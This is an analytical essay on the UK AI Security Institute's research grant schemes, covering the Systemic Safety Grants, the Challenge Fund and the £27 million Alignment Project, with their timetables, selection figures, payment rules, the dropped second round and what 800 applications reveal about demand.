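Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic" AI safety at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. This research looks at how hospitals, banks, transport networks and other parts of society cope as they come to rely on AI. The institute originally called the scheme *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* and expected to make about 20 exploratory grants, then invite larger bids. It said it would publish the application details "in due course".

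The first phase accounted for £4 million of the £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Applications closed on 26 November 2024, six months after the announcement, and the institute promised to name the winners by January, according to Digital Watch's *AI safety institute launches £8.5 million initiative to enhance systemic safety research*.

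It probably missed that date. The AI Security Institute's announcement of the winners, *Strengthening AI resilience*, is undated, but it uses the name the institute adopted in February 2025 and was online by 25 April. Unless someone updated the name afterwards, the announcement was up to three months late, and the "fast grants" took nine to 11 months from the summit to the awards. The winners may have heard earlier.

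The selection was thorough for such a small sum. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the process. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice, funding at most 6.7% of applicants.

The 20 projects are much more varied than the institute's own research. The Health and Safety Executive's research centre is working on AI in high-hazard industries, Ulster University on AI agents in judicial decisions, and a University of Oxford team on the safety of agents that operate a computer. Every project lists a British organisation first, and only two have partners abroad. Few of these researchers would have been obvious recruits for a team that tests language models, which is a good argument for paying them through grants.

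The first phase's twenty grants of up to £200,000 cost at most £4 million, leaving at least £4.5 million of the announced total. The institute's grants page later listed applications as closed and didn't mention a second phase. The remaining money may have gone to the next two schemes, or the institute may never have received it.

### The Challenge Fund's 12 weeks

The £5 million Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 for work closer to the institute's own: preventing misuse of AI models, controlling them, aligning them with human intentions, and making society more resilient. Universities and nonprofits anywhere could apply. Grants were £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so the fund could pay for 25 to 100 projects.

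The institute took applications continuously, so good researchers didn't have to wait for the next deadline. It promised a decision within 12 weeks of submission, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives a timetable of about ten weeks at most, with two to four weeks for shortlisting, about two weeks to improve the proposal with one of the institute's researchers, and up to four weeks for the decision.

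The AI Security Institute's official listing for applicants, *AISI Challenge Fund*, instead allowed 12 weeks for shortlisting alone. With the other two stages, a decision could take 18 weeks. It's unclear which version came first, but if this one came later, the institute had probably found that it couldn't read applications as fast as they arrived.

The fund closed on 1 August 2025, so the last applicants should have had an answer by 24 October. The closing notice on Contracts Finder (2025), a government website, gives a start date more than five months later, 1 April 2026. It lists the same day as the end date, so someone may have entered it only to complete the form. The grants page has no decision dates and no totals for applications or awards, so it doesn't show whether the institute kept its promise.

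Applicants had to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This requirement is very close to the test of absorption, and few funders ask for it so directly. But every applicant has a reason to claim that the work depends on the grant.

### The Alignment Project

The institute opened its largest scheme, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025, two days before the Challenge Fund closed. The scheme funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. It offered up to £1 million per project, five times the Challenge Fund's maximum, and companies could apply too.

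The institute's £15 million fund, worth around $20 million, was large for this field. Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The institute's money, however, was for projects that could last up to two years.

The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* set an ambitious timetable. Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September, to send a short expression of interest. The institute planned to shortlist teams within a week, then give each four weeks to write a full proposal with a "research sponsor", one of the institute's own researchers. A separate panel would assess the proposals, and applicants would hear the outcome between 5 and 19 November. Successful teams would start within two weeks of signing the agreement.

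The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is just under 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted. The 60 projects are in eight countries, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

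The government published that release on 19 February 2026, nearly seven months (204 days) after the launch. This was three months after the latest date by which the institute had promised to tell applicants its decisions, but that promise did not cover a public announcement. Ministers timed the news for the AI Impact Summit in India. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute with two winning projects, published its own article the same day, so at least some winners must have known beforehand, though it is unclear how long.

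Even on its planned timetable, the Alignment Project would have taken 56 to 70 days from the deadline to a decision, about twice as long as OpenAI planned for its Fast Grants. Most of the extra time was for the four weeks of help with full proposals, which seems worthwhile if it improved the projects.

The winners come from mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields as well as computer science. Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. One of their ideas is to control what a system remembers and forgets. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

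LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The institute said it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first review, and an advisory board that helps set research priorities doesn't necessarily choose who gets grants. In a field this small, a funder's expert advisers or their colleagues will often want grants too.

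### How much of the £27 million did the first round commit?

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described the £27 million as the total "available" for alignment research. By 13 August it reported on the scheme's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that the first round had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

The later account is more specific, and an average of £450,000 a project would be well within the permitted range. However, someone may have carelessly changed "available" to "awarded". The first round probably committed most of the money, but the wording is too inconsistent to be sure it committed all of it.

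The total also combines different kinds of support from more than a dozen organisations. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £12 million added to the fund in February. Some support comes as cloud computing, and companies may get venture capital in exchange for shares, which is an investment rather than a grant. Funders can also use their own terms. Amii's two projects, for example, get their money through a Canadian research programme. Working out how much the Alignment Project has spent would require figures from many of these organisations.

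The institute's payment rules slow spending. It pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025), a set of answers for applicants. A £450,000 project that ran for 18 months from March 2026 and spent evenly would have received six payments of £25,000, a third of its award, by the end of September. If all 60 projects followed this pattern, the fund would have paid out £9 million of its £27 million seven months after announcing the awards.

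Paying grants in arrears protects public money, but recipients have to cover salaries until they are reimbursed. That could be a serious problem for a small nonprofit, though a large university can manage it without much trouble.

The institute recommended that projects using its own money last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the scheme as a whole. This was probably because of the financial year, since a four-month project starting in early December would finish around the end of March, when a department's yearly budget ends. If the winners didn't start until late February or March, most of their costs would have fallen in the following year, when the institute's allocation was lower.

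Short projects make recruitment difficult. One applicant pointed out that starting within two weeks left no time to hire anyone, and that any delay would leave less time for the project. The institute replied that teams could include recruitment time in their plans and that it wouldn't reject a strong proposal just for doing so. It also accepted later start dates where necessary. Even so, a professor who already has students and engineers has a big advantage in a six-month project.

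### The missing second round

When the government announced the first 60 grants, it said a second round was due to open in summer 2026. In March, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still told researchers to expect this round. By 13 August, the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

The institute gave no reason on the scheme's home page. It may have been short of money. If the first round used the whole £27 million, the institute needed new contributions before it could hold another, and its own budget had also fallen that year. Government reorganisation is another possible reason, since applications had gone through the funding portal of DSIT, a department that ministers abolished in July.

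The scheme was also losing one of its main supporters inside the institute. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he would soon leave for family reasons and start a nonprofit for alignment research. His departure alone wouldn't explain the decision, because the institute had a team working on alignment.

The change of plan hurts researchers who were counting on a later round. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and reapply, and a university can't easily keep a researcher employed while waiting for a round with no date. The extra £120 million announced in October could pay for another round, but the Treasury didn't promise one.

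### What do 800 applications prove?

Researchers applied for far more money than the fund had. If every team had asked for the minimum of £50,000, the requests would have totalled £40 million. At £450,000 each, they would have totalled £360 million, 13 times the enlarged fund.

The application numbers don't measure how many people wanted to work on alignment, because a researcher could submit several proposals and a university could submit as many as it liked. The institute also encouraged unsuccessful applicants to its two earlier schemes to try this one, so some of the 800 teams may also be among the 300 that applied for Systemic Safety Grants. Applying also took little effort. The first form had a strict word limit, needed only a rough budget, and didn't require the university's approval in advance. These are sensible ways to save researchers' time, but they also increase the number of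 speculative applications.

The February money is the best evidence that some good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. OpenAI said that its contribution increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support without changing how the institute chose them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. At £450,000 a project, the original £15 million would have paid for 33, so the other 27 winners probably got their grants because of the extra money. The institute's rules required each of them to pass on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. OpenAI and the institute both had an interest in describing these projects as good, but the institute evidently hadn't run out of shortlisted projects even after the fund grew by 80%.

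That still leaves about 740 unsuccessful applications. The 41 of these that reached the shortlist may have included more good projects, but the institute judged the rest only on a short form. Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback, so they may not know whether their idea was weak or the money had run out. The Systemic Safety Grants are even less informative about how many good projects went unfunded, because the institute decided to fund around 20 projects before it saw any proposals, and the success rate would have been low however many of the 300 applications were good.

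In *The Alignment Project*, a call for proposals on a government grants website, the AI Security Institute welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. But it told career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of relevant work, and it would not fund training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. Doctoral students could not lead a project unless their university employed them.

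These rules favour established researchers from other fields over people at the start of their careers. The winners in Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* fit this description. John Duchi, an associate professor of statistics and electrical engineering, leads a project with two other professors on the data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. A statistician who turns to alignment is a gain for the field, and will probably contribute sooner than a new student. It is unclear whether most of the 60 winners had worked on alignment before, but the institute could find out fairly easily, since it asked applicants about their publications.

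The institute received 800 applications, but it may not have had enough staff to manage many more projects. Reading the applications at half an hour each would take 400 hours, or ten people working full time for the planned week. The shortlist required more work. If each research sponsor helped three teams, the 101 teams needed about 34 sponsors, a third of the institute's technical staff, for four weeks. Sponsors also typically hold monthly calls with the winners. Doubling the number of grants would have taken more time from researchers the institute had worked hard to recruit, unless it found mentors elsewhere or gave winners less help.

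Outside reviewers can help assess applications. The Systemic Safety Grants used about one reviewer for every two applications, and at that rate the Alignment Project would have needed 400. But many of the people best qualified to judge alignment proposals were probably applicants.

In two years, the institute could ask the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out what became of their projects, and compare their answers with the work of the 60 winners. This would help to show what the grants achieved. If 30 of the 41 had found other money and done much the same research, the grants would have added much less than £27 million worth of work. If only five had gone ahead, most of the winners' research probably depended on the grants. The comparison would be imperfect, because the winners presumably had stronger proposals, but it would be a better measure of absorption than the number of applications.
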